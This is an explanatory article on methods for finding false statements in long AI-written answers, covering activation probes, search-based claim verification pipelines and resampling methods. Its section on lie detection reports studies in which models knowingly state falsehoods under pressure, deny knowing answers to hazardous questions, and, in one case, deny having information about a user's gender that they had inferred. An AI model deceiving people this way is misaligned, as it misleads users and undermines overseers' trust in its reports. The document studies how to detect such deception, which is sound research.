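# Checking long AI answers for falsehoods: activation probes and claim-by-claim verification

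## What it means to flag a falsehood in a long answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with several paragraphs, and a long answer usually mixes true statements with false ones. Falsehood detection means finding the false statements, or at least deciding whether an answer contains any. Two families of methods do this. Claim-by-claim verification splits the answer into claims, which are statements that can be true or false, and checks each one, often against search results. Activation probing runs a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computed while generating the answer, without splitting the text into claims.

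### Why one label for the whole answer is too coarse

Much of the research developed around short questions, whose answers contain one claim and need only one label. Judging the entire response at once is still the most widely studied setting, according to *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) argues that one label is not enough for a long answer, which may date a historical event correctly but invent the people who took part. Labeling the whole answer "false" also doesn't show where the error is or how much of the text it affects, as the survey of benchmarks in *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) points out. One answer can also contain different kinds of errors. *DECK* (2026) gives the example of a biography that repeats a common misconception and makes up some obscure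 dates.

Length alone makes a label for the whole answer less informative. If every claim had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 64% of answers with 20 claims would contain at least one error, but most of the answers with errors would still have at least 90% of their claims right.

Counting errors by claim or by response can even change which model looks more reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports error rates for ChatGPT conversations with browsing enabled. It found that 12.7% of the claims made by the model o3 were incorrect, against 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. But 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. This may be partly because o3 made more claims per response, and so had more chances to make an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) still reports both the share of claims with an error and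 the share of responses with at least one.

### Contradicted, unsupported, disbelieved

Suppose a biography gives 1931 as the year an engineer earned her degree, but she earned it in 1934. The claim is false in the plainest sense, because it does not match what happened.

A checker can only compare a claim with a body of evidence, such as an encyclopedia article or a page of search results. That evidence can support the claim, contradict it or leave it undetermined. If the article leaves out the year of the degree, both the false claim about the year and the correct claim that she graduated in 1934 are undetermined. Belikova and Rykov therefore separate the question of whether a statement is true from whether the designated source supports it, since the source may lack support for a true statement or may be wrong and fully support a false one.

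The third target is the model's own belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish the model's statement *S*, its belief *B* and the ground truth *T*. Accuracy compares *B* with *T*, and honesty compares *S* with *B*. A model that has learned the wrong year and repeats it is inaccurate but honest. They obtained *S* by putting each model under pressure, for instance by having it write publicity for someone whom the truth would embarrass. They then measured *B* by asking about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and recorded "no belief" when the replies were inconsistent. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence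 about current ones, but they show that a factual accuracy score cannot be used to measure honesty.

The word *hallucination* doesn't distinguish between these targets. In its broad sense, it covers any false or unfounded statement, whether or not the model knows it is false. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would limit the word to confident errors, excluding replies such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1931". They reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

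### Knowing falsehoods

A lie detector needs the third target. As Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a model can simply be mistaken, for example about an event after its training data ended, and nobody should expect a lie detector to catch that.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a response as containing a *knowing falsehood* if the model believes at least one statement it asserts in its final response to be false, given everything that came before the response, including any hidden reasoning. The definition requires no intent to deceive, whereas Ren and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if it is meant to be taken as true. The statement also doesn't have to be false. If a model wrongly believes a date is 1931 and writes 1934 to mislead, it has produced a knowing falsehood even if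 1934 is correct. The definition in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) would exclude this case, since it requires a false statement from a model that demonstrably knows the truth.

All of this depends on being able to say what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three tests:

- Evidence in the context. The conversation already contains clear evidence for a fact, such as a database result giving 1934, and the model then asserts the opposite.
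- A neutral version of the question. The prompt contains some pressure or incentive to give a particular answer. Researchers remove the pressure, change as little else as possible, and see whether the model now reliably gives a different answer.
- Training. The model has performed well on training data that it could not have predicted well without absorbing the fact.

A falsehood is *contextual* if the first test is enough to identify it, and anyone with the transcript can label it. The rest are *introspective*, because labeling them requires facts about the model that aren't in the transcript. Falsehoods about well-known facts that any competent model must have learned in training fall in between, and Hollinsworth and colleagues call them *pseudo-contextual*. Contextual examples are easy to collect and work for any model, while each introspective example needs separate evidence about the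 model under study.

In one introspective experiment, researchers used multiple-choice exam questions. They kept a question only if the model chose the same letter in all ten neutral attempts, then added a hint that pointed to another letter. If the model switched, they counted the new answer as deceptive.

That step is open to challenge, because a hint that looks like an answer key is also evidence about the right answer, and a model that switches may have changed its mind. Ren and colleagues left out prompts such as "new evidence suggests" for this reason. Smith and colleagues found that even a bare assertion can have this effect. When they told Google's model Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise. It was easier when the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen". They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed what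 the model believed about itself, so that "I am Qwen" was closer to an honest error than to a lie.

A reworded question can also mislead. Kim and colleagues found that some wrong answers become correct when the question is paraphrased without adding information. They compare this to people who readily say how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. The model had the knowledge but failed to use it. Such an error should not count as a lie, so the neutral test needs an identifiable pressure that explains the wrong answer.

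A weakness of the training test is that a model fine-tuned to say false things may not be lying. Researchers often train such models to get known examples of lying, but *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) observes that a model trained to call the sky green may come to believe it, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. The paper examines seven families of such models and finds limited evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. The replacement models it introduces give better grounds for attributing such a belief. One model, trained to think that its user is a woman, chose feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, reasoned explicitly that the user was female, and then denied having any information about the user's gender.

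No experiment will settle whether a model is lying when it plays a role, because the disagreement is about whose belief should count. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes the contrary in the context where it speaks. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) instead compares the statement with the beliefs of the default assistant, so a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it says the Earth is flat. Two detectors can therefore disagree about the same sentence and each be right by its own definition.

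### Tokens, activations and probes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes, layer by layer, long lists of numbers called activations. These can depend on that token and earlier ones, but not on later ones. In "The earth is round", only the activations at "round" can reflect the whole sentence. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, an essay by two philosophers, explains that researchers commonly read the activations at a statement's last token because any judgement the model has formed of the statement should be available there.

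A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property such as falsehood. Researchers run labelled statements through the model, record the activations and fit the probe to the labels. The model itself need not change. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, each number in the activation vector *h* gets a weight, and the probability of falsehood is

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With only three activations, *h* = (0.4, −0.3, 0.6), weights *w* = (1, −2, 0.5) and *b* = −0.3, the sum is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.0, and *p* is about 0.73. Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

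The formula can score an entire answer or a single token. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) average the activations over all the tokens of a response and score the average, which takes one multiplication of two vectors per response. This is a whole-passage probe, which gives the answer one score. Obeso and colleagues use a token-level probe, which applies the formula at every token as the model writes.

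A probe learns to predict its training labels, so it may track something that only correlates with falsehood in the training set. The philosophers' essay lists possibilities such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and contains no negation". A probe that tracked either of these could do well on simple test sentences and still fail elsewhere.

### Recall, false positive rate and AUROC

Suppose a detector checks 110 claims, of which 10 are false and 100 are true, and flags 8 of the false ones and 5 of the true ones. Its recall, the share of false claims that it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of true claims that it flags, is 5%. Still, 5 of the 13 flags are mistakes, because there are ten times as many true claims as false ones.

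Recall and the false positive rate both depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. Lowering the threshold can raise either figure but never reduces it. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false item scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. Suppose two false claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true claims score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one true claim, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. For a lie detector, the false items are lies and the true items are honest answers.

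An AUROC below 0.5 means that a probe scores honest answers above lies more often than not. Al Zami and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.12 for an existing lie probe on a set of replies in which a model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. A probe trained in the same way on a different layer ranked these replies well, but flagged none of the lies at a threshold that 1% of ordinary answers exceed. A detector can therefore have a good AUROC and zero recall. For example, if every lie scores 0.4, every honest answer scores 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the detector ranks the answers perfectly but flags none of the lies.

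### One biography in three versions

The differences between the methods are easiest to see in a single passage. Suppose the engineer's biography is 400 tokens long and contains 20 claims of 20 tokens each. Claim 12 (tokens 221 to 240) gives the year of her degree.

Version A gives the year of her degree as 1931. This is an honest mistake, because the model has learned the wrong year and gives it even when the question is neutral. Version B has the same prompt and the same 400 tokens, but a different model wrote it. That model answers 1934 whenever the question is neutral, and it wrote 1931 because the prompt asked for a biography in which she qualifies before building her first bridge in 1932. In version C, all 20 claims are true, including the year of the degree, but their order is misleading. The sentence about auditors finding money missing from her firm in 1952 comes right before the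 sentence about her leaving the firm that year. She had left in January to teach, ten months before the audit.

The table shows each method's output and the result it would return if it reproduced its intended labels without error. The whole-passage probe in the table is meant to detect falsehoods the model states knowingly, and the token-level probe is meant to detect hallucinations.

| Method | Output | Version A | Version B | Version C |
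|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim verification | 20 labels, one per claim | Claim 12 unsupported | Claim 12 unsupported | All supported |
| Whole-passage probe | 1 score | Low | High | Low |
| Token-level probe | 400 scores, one per token | High within tokens 221–240 | High within tokens 221–240 | Low throughout |

A verifier that reads only the text can't distinguish versions A and B because their words are identical. The activations can differ because two different models computed them. Such pairs also occur in real transcripts, where Al Zami and colleagues count 190 replies from one model that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The model had been shown to know the answer in 78 of these cases, and the denial was honest in the other 112. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise tested their probes on a denial that is a lie from one model and honest from another.

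No method in the table flags version C, the biography that leads readers to suspect a theft using only true statements, and none is meant to. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude statements that are misleading but true, and Ren and colleagues count only explicit falsehoods.

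## How claim-by-claim checking works

Claim-by-claim verification systems differ mainly in how finely they split the text, when they search, and whether they check claims one at a time or together.

### One sentence, step by step

Suppose the engineer in the biography is called Ruth Alder, and the sentence with the wrong year reads: "She earned her degree in civil engineering in 1931, and the following year she completed her first bridge, which is still a joy to cross." A typical pipeline checks this sentence in five steps.

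1. Extract the claims. A language model splits the sentence into separate statements: she earned a degree in civil engineering in 1931, she completed her first bridge the following year, and the bridge is still a joy to cross.
2. Make each claim self-contained. A search engine can't tell who "she" is or which year "the following year" means, so the model rewrites the statement about the bridge as "Ruth Alder completed her first bridge in 1932." Researchers call this rewriting decontextualization.
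3. Drop what nobody can verify. Whether the bridge is a joy to cross is a matter of opinion, so the pipeline discards that statement.
4. Search for evidence. The pipeline sends each remaining claim to a search engine, or looks it up in a fixed source such as Wikipedia, and keeps the most relevant passages.
5. Label each claim. The verifier, usually another language model, reads the claim next to the passages. If they confirm both the bridge and the year, it should label that claim "supported". The claim about the degree should come out as "unsupported", the label that most pipelines use both when the evidence contradicts a claim and when it leaves the claim undetermined.

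The model can also rewrite the sentence before splitting it, as in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026). In one call per sentence, the model picks out the checkable part, resolves its references, notes relations such as cause, time or attribution, and splits the sentence into claims that preserve those relations. If the surrounding text doesn't settle what a reference means, the model reports that it cannot make the sentence self-contained.

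### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scored each AI-written biography by the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports. It checked atomic facts rather than whole sentences because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of those sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. People did the checking at first, at about $4 per biography. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58.3%, and those of PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

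The automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and asks a model whether the fact is true or false. ChatGPT scored its own biographies at 90% when it judged them from memory, but at 65% when it had passages to read, which is much closer to the human figure.

Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for their automatic score, but they calculated it by comparing averages, so a false fact marked "supported" and a true fact marked "unsupported" cancel out. The low error rate also depends on choosing the right variant of the score for each model. The variant that was off by 0.4 points on ChatGPT's biographies was off by 9.9 points on PerplexityAI's. As a checker, ChatGPT was better than a smaller model at judging individual facts, but most of its mistakes were false facts it marked "supported".

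FActScore's extraction step leaves pronouns in place, so it can produce claims like "His notable film credits include The Game." SAFE, a pipeline that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, added steps that rewrite vague references and remove claims irrelevant to the question. It also checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia, with up to five searches per claim.

*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE's relevance check removed some claims worth checking. It also found that the extraction step produced trivia such as "3.2 is a number" and split one description of a museum, Longwood House, into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." Such overlap gives a single statement extra weight in the final score.

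VeriScore combines extraction, rewriting and filtering in one step. It gives the model each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after. The model extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as time and place. It should return two claims from Alder's sentence, one about the degree and one about the bridge. A stricter split would separate the subject of the degree from its year. When Magomere and colleagues ran both extraction prompts on the same model and the same sentences from PerplexityAI's biographies, FActScore's prompt produced 10.8 claims per sentence, compared with 2.5 for VeriScore's.

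Song and colleagues asked three annotators to compare lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore and choose the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content. The annotators preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments. The test favored VeriScore, though, because VeriScore was designed to meet that criterion and because Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

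VeriScore uses each claim as a Google search query and collects the titles and snippets of up to ten results as evidence. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it. Annotators who labeled 320 claims this way found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive ones into one "unsupported" label.

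An "unsupported" label usually means that the search results didn't settle whether the claim was true, not that they refuted it. Some claims were too vague to look up, such as one about "a systematic review" published in a named journal in 2019. For others, the results confirmed the separate parts of the claim but not the connection between them.

### One pass over the whole answer

Checking every claim separately is slow. VeriScore makes about 60 model calls and searches to check a typical answer, according to *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025). *VeriFastScore* instead extracts and verifies all the claims in a single model call. It first searches Google using each unedited sentence of the answer as a query. It then puts all the results, about 4,000 tokens, into one prompt together with the answer. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, uses this prompt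 to list the claims and label each one.

This makes the search cruder. The query for Alder's sentence would begin with "She", without identifying her. Rajendhran and colleagues rely on the searches for neighboring sentences, which may well find the page needed to check this one.

The model was trained to imitate VeriScore, so its main test measures agreement with VeriScore rather than whether its labels are correct. With evidence from whole-sentence searches, the model reproduced both VeriScore's claim and its label in 66% of cases, gave the claim a different label in 17.6%, and missed the claim in 15%. GPT-4o, prompted with only three examples, missed 71% of the claims.

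One of the researchers also manually checked 401 claims from 21 answers. The model had invented none of them, but 8.5% of its labels were wrong, mostly because it marked unsupported claims as supported. It also left out claims in 29% of the answers. In half of those answers, it extracted claims only from the last few sentences, so any error near the beginning would have gone unchecked.

### Grouping claims and reusing evidence

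Related claims often need the same evidence, so a pipeline that checks them separately retrieves the same pages repeatedly. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to manage the whole process and decide when a search is worthwhile.

The model lists the answer's claims, tags each with its main subject and with high, medium or low confidence, and groups the claims that share a subject. If it tagged every claim in a group with high confidence, it labels them from memory. Otherwise it searches, writes a one-sentence memo of what it found and labels every claim in the group. The memo stays in the model's context, so the model can use it for later claims without searching again. In Alder's biography, nearly every claim would have Alder as its subject, so the model might have to label them all from one or two searches.

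To teach this routine, Zheng and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write demonstrations. It was given the correct labels in advance but still had to reach them through real searches or common knowledge. The researchers kept 1,447 demonstrations that passed their checks and trained smaller models on them. An optional second round of training uses pairs of transcripts that differ only in their labels to teach the model to interpret the same evidence more accurately.

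The system depends on the model's confidence estimates, which are only partly reliable. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, EAVer's labels were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that familiar subjects lead to searches that are too broad. Pages about Einstein mention both the 1921 Nobel Prize and its presentation in 1922, so a model can easily mislabel the claim that he won it in 1922. Searches for obscure names are narrower and return better-matched evidence.

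### How many unsupported claims get through

Zheng and colleagues compared EAVer with four of the pipelines described so far and with FIRE, a 2025 pipeline that keeps searching until it can decide on a claim. They also tested models that judged the claims without searching. The two test sets were 22,532 claims from the VeriFastScore data and the 6,954 human-labeled claims in FaStFact-Bench.

The false support rate is the share of unsupported claims that a verifier wrongly labels supported. Macro-F1 also accounts for supported claims wrongly labeled unsupported. It is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Each F1 score combines precision (how often the label is right when the verifier uses it) with recall (the share of claims deserving the label that receive it). A verifier therefore can't get a high Macro-F1 by approving everything. If 70% of the claims are supported, a verifier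 that approves all of them is right 70% of the time, but its Macro-F1 is only about 41%.

| Method | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore data | False support, VeriFastScore data | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench | False support, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 49.54% | 89.18% | 54.30% | 89.72% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 61.30% | 74.23% | 70.73% | 61.45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 62.66% | 72.53% | 70.75% | 41.18% |
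| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 65.11% | 68.79% | 72.21% | 42.11% |
| FActScore | 64.83% | 56.57% | 64.58% | 47.39% |
| SAFE | 63.40% | 64.01% | 62.10% | 65.60% |
| VeriScore | 63.38% | 55.47% | 60.89% | 50.25% |
| FIRE | 63.40% | 64.00% | 69.32% | 48.13% |
| VeriFastScore | 70.55% | 38.28% | 64.99% | 36.32% |
| EAVer with Qwen3-8B | 73.43% | 41.57% | 74.05% | 35.87% |

Models without search accept too many claims, as ChatGPT did in 2023. On the VeriFastScore data, even Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 68.79% of the unsupported claims, while VeriFastScore accepted 38.28%. Access to a search engine is not enough, since SAFE ran more searches than any other pipeline and still accepted about 65% of the unsupported claims on both test sets.

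On the human-labeled claims, VeriFastScore and EAVer had nearly the same false support rate, but EAVer's Macro-F1 was nine points higher. This suggests that VeriFastScore wrongly rejected more supported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher Macro-F1 on these claims than any of the older pipelines, although it could not search. EAVer's results depend on the model it uses. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced Qwen3-8B, EAVer's false support rate on FaStFact-Bench rose to 58.53%.

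The results on the VeriFastScore data deserve less weight, because VeriScore produced the reference labels. When Zheng and colleagues ran VeriScore again, using GPT-4.1, it marked as supported 55% of the claims that were originally labeled unsupported. The new run used a different model and fresh search results, so much of the error the table reports on this test set may come from unstable labels. On both test sets, no method in the table caught more than about 64% of the unsupported claims it was scored on.

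### Misses multiply

These false support rates cover only claims that the pipeline extracted and the researchers could match to a reference claim. A false claim that the extraction step overlooks never reaches the verifier, so it also goes unflagged. The share of false claims that the whole pipeline finds is therefore

recall = (share of false claims extracted) × (share of extracted false claims caught).

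Suppose extraction finds 80 out of 100 false claims. With a false support rate of 38%, the verifier passes about 30 of those 80 as supported and flags about 50. The 20 claims that extraction missed are never checked, so even a perfect verifier could flag no more than 80.

The 80% is an assumption, because the published extraction figures do not separate false claims from true ones. It is not unusually pessimistic, given that VeriFastScore missed 15% of the claims VeriScore had found. The real figure could be lower if models tend to miss the kinds of claims that are often wrong.

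### Checking a model against itself

A search helps only if the evidence exists and the search engine finds it. Resampling methods need no outside evidence. They have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning sign. The idea is that facts tend to stay the same from one answer to the next, while hallucinations vary and contradict each other (*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, 2026).

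*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applied this idea to whole passages. Its simplest variant scores a passage badly if its words are rare in the other samples. Another variant asks a language model, which can be the one being checked, whether the samples support the text. When GPT-3 scored its own passages this way using four samples, its scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, compared with 0.65 for single-word frequencies using 20 samples.

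Counting words is a poor way to measure disagreement, because a model can state the same fact in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning instead. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

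*SE* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread over more groups.

To check a long answer such as a biography, Farquhar and colleagues first split it into claims and have a model write questions that each claim would answer, such as "When did Ruth Alder earn her degree?" The original model answers each question three more times. They compute the entropy over these answers and the original claim, then average it over all the questions for that claim. They use questions because if the model rewrote the next sentence of the biography several times, one version could describe the subject's family and another her profession, and that difference wouldn't show whether either was true.

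Suppose the model has made up the year, and the four answers are 1931, 1929, 1934 and 1936. Each group holds a quarter of the answers, and the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If two answers say 1931 and two say 1934, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. In version A of the biography, the model has learned the wrong year and repeats it every time, so the entropy is zero and the check misses the error.

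Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address such errors. It is meant to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. It isn't designed to detect lies either. In version B, though, the model has learned the right year and writes 1931 only because of the prompt. If the follow-up question left out that prompt, the three new answers would all be 1934, and the entropy would rise to 0.56. If the question included it, the model might repeat 1931, and the entropy would stay at zero.

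In tests on short answers, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy computed from the exact wording and a simple classifier trained on the model's final activations each reached 0.69. The test on long answers was much smaller, with 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. In that test, semantic entropy did better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct date.

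### Comparing a claim with whole answers

There is a simpler way to use the samples, which avoids writing questions. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, call it claim-response entailment. The model writes *m* new answers to the original prompt, and a small language model estimates the probability *e* that each new answer entails the claim *s*. The claim's score is the average,

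*c*(*s*) = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₘ) / *m*.

If five new biographies of Alder give probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05 for the claim about her degree, the claim's score is their average, 0.58. A low score suggests a hallucination. This method would miss the error in version A, where the model keeps repeating 1931. It would probably miss the error in version B too, because every new answer comes from the same prompt that led the model to write 1931.

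A biography that leaves out the degree doesn't entail the claim either, so a true but minor detail can get a low score. Bouchard and colleagues also tried a formula that lowers the score only when a new answer contradicts the claim. It did worse for every model and dataset they tested, which suggests that omissions are informative too.

Graph methods also extract the claims from all the new answers. They then build a network that links each claim to every answer that entails it. Counting a claim's links amounts to claim-response entailment. Other measures, such as closeness centrality, use more of the network. Closeness centrality is high when few steps separate a claim from all the other claims and answers, so it depends on both how many answers contain the claim and how many other claims appear alongside it. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) also uses graphs, but it turns the answers into networks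 of facts and compares those networks.

### Which resampling method works best

Bouchard and colleagues tested these methods on 500 requests for biographies and 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models wrote the answers: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. For most methods, each model wrote one original answer and ten more for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the claims and labeled them by comparing them with the relevant Wikipedia article. GPT-4o agreed with 89% to 92% of the labels in samples.

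The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models, using the best-scoring version of each method for each model. The matched-sentence method compares each sentence with the most similar sentence in every new answer.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment and variants | 0.724–0.794 | 0.669–0.718 |
| Graph methods | 0.727–0.800 | 0.664–0.716 |
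| Questions about each claim | 0.618–0.654 | 0.555–0.590 |
| Sentence-response entailment and variants | 0.652–0.716 | 0.565–0.670 |
| Matched sentences | 0.615–0.696 | 0.573–0.669 |
| Questions about each sentence | 0.646–0.690 | 0.549–0.633 |

Claim-response entailment scored highest or within 0.01 of the highest in all ten combinations of model and dataset. Graph methods sometimes scored slightly higher, but they require far more work because a model has to extract the claims from every new answer and merge the lists. Entailment also needed few new answers. Going from one to three gave most of the improvement, and using more than five added almost nothing.

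For every model and dataset, the best claim-level method beat the best sentence-level method. Part of the gap comes from the task rather than the method. A sentence counts as wrong if any part of it is wrong, and a mostly true sentence with one wrong date is hard to rate on a single scale. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of claims were correct but only 46% of sentences were.

The weak results for questions about claims don't necessarily contradict Farquhar and colleagues, who used larger pieces of text that could contain several atomic claims. Very small claims are hard to turn into good questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." If the question asks what her profession was, "comedian" is also correct, but its disagreement with the claim looks like an error. Asking whether she was an actor gives away the answer.

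Even the best scores rank many incorrect claims as more reliable than correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.80, this happens in a fifth of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect claim. The topics in the science and geography set were also those with the longest Wikipedia articles in their categories, so the results may not hold for obscure subjects, where hallucinations are more likely.

The scores are still useful for removing doubtful claims. When Bouchard and colleagues deleted the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. The model had repeated most of the remaining errors across its answers.

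## What is lost when a passage is split into claims

Checking claims against either search results or new answers requires a list of claims, but no rule settles how small a claim should be. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban." This splits into one claim about each state, and those split further, for example into the claims that some state has banned plastic bags, that California has banned something, and that California exists. Because the splitting has no clear end, they judge extraction methods by whether the text entails the claims, whether the claims cover everything checkable in it, and whether each claim has enough context to get the right verdict, rather than by how atomic the claims are.

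### The same biographies with different scores

Many pipelines report the share of claims that are supported, and this share depends on how finely they split the text. Suppose a pipeline splits the sentence about Ruth Alder into two claims, one about her degree and one about her first bridge. Only the claim about the bridge is supported, so the sentence scores 50%. If the pipeline splits the claim about the degree into three (she earned a degree, it was in civil engineering, she earned it in 1931), only one of the three is unsupported, and the score rises to 75% even though the sentence and its error are the same.

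Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) found in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that a text's FActScore depends on how it is split into claims. Every unsupported claim lowers the score of the model that wrote the text, even if the splitting step introduced the error.

In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) measured the effect on the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 language models. They produced claims in five ways and checked them all with the same verifier, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

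| How the claims were produced | Claims per biography | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Split, then add context to each claim | 43.5 | 46.0% |
| Add context to each sentence, then split | 45.5 | 44.6% |
| Single-step method (DnD), claims without context | 36.0 | 35.9% |
| Single-step method (DnD), claims with context | 36.0 | 47.7% |

The number of claims explains little of the difference. Adding context after splitting raised the score by 13 points without changing the number of claims. In the single-step method, adding context changed about 16% of the verdicts from unsupported to supported and about 3% from supported to unsupported. In nearly half of the claims that became supported, a name had replaced a pronoun. The verifier apparently handled claims about "she" or "he" poorly, even though its instructions named the subject of the biography.

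Stronger verifiers may cope better with missing context. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) tested GPT-4 on sentences paired with the documents they should agree with. Adding the missing context to the sentences did not change GPT-4's average accuracy, probably because the document already made it clear whom or what each sentence was about. Tang and colleagues still expect context to matter when a pipeline has to search for the document first.

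### Adding context makes a claim bigger

Decontextualizing a claim can make it less atomic, because each added detail is one more thing that can be wrong. Suppose a model expands "She completed her first bridge in 1932" to "Ruth Alder, who earned her degree in 1931, completed her first bridge in 1932." If the detail about her degree is wrong, the whole claim fails even though the bridge and its date are right. The pipeline then counts the same error twice, once in this claim and once in the separate claim about her degree.

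Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze found a case like this in a biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The claim "He began his wrestling career" was true. The verifier rejected the rewritten version, which added a real name that belongs to a different wrestler.

Another drawback of adding context before splitting is that the splitter also turns the context into claims, and may do so again for every sentence. One biography of Dr. Dre produced several versions of the claim that he is a rapper, and some survived a filter meant to remove duplicates.

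*DNDSCORE* addresses this by showing the verifier both versions. The verifier judges only the short claim and uses the longer one to understand it. This gave the right verdict for the wrestler, but the score still depended on the splitting method. Depending on how the claims and context were produced, the same biographies scored between 41.5% and 61.5%, a wider range than before. The experiment did not compare the verdicts with human labels, so these averages can't show which verdicts were right.

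A claim can also look complete but lack important context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. An extractor might return "John Smith supports government regulations." If a search finds that he opposes regulation of health care, the verifier may reject the claim, even though the original sentence was right.

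They therefore judge context by its effect on the verdict. A model rewrites each claim to include as much context as possible, and the pipeline searches for evidence and reaches a verdict separately for the original and the rewritten claim. With Google as the search engine, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on the extraction method. A difference doesn't show which verdict was wrong. The longer claim has more details to support, so it may fail only because the search results omit one of them.

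For another 8% to 10% of claims, both versions were supported, but the evidence for the short version did not support the long one. One of their examples is "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about the architect of Trump's immigration policies. A page about John Miller, who designs buildings, would support the claim. The sentence is about Stephen Miller, so the verdict would be correct but based on evidence about a different person.

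### How often extraction goes wrong

Metropolitansky and Larson also introduce an extraction method called Claimify, which looks for sentences with more than one reading. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" leaves open whether both companies did both things. If the surrounding text doesn't settle the question, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. This avoids checking a claim the writer never made, but it leaves the sentence unchecked.

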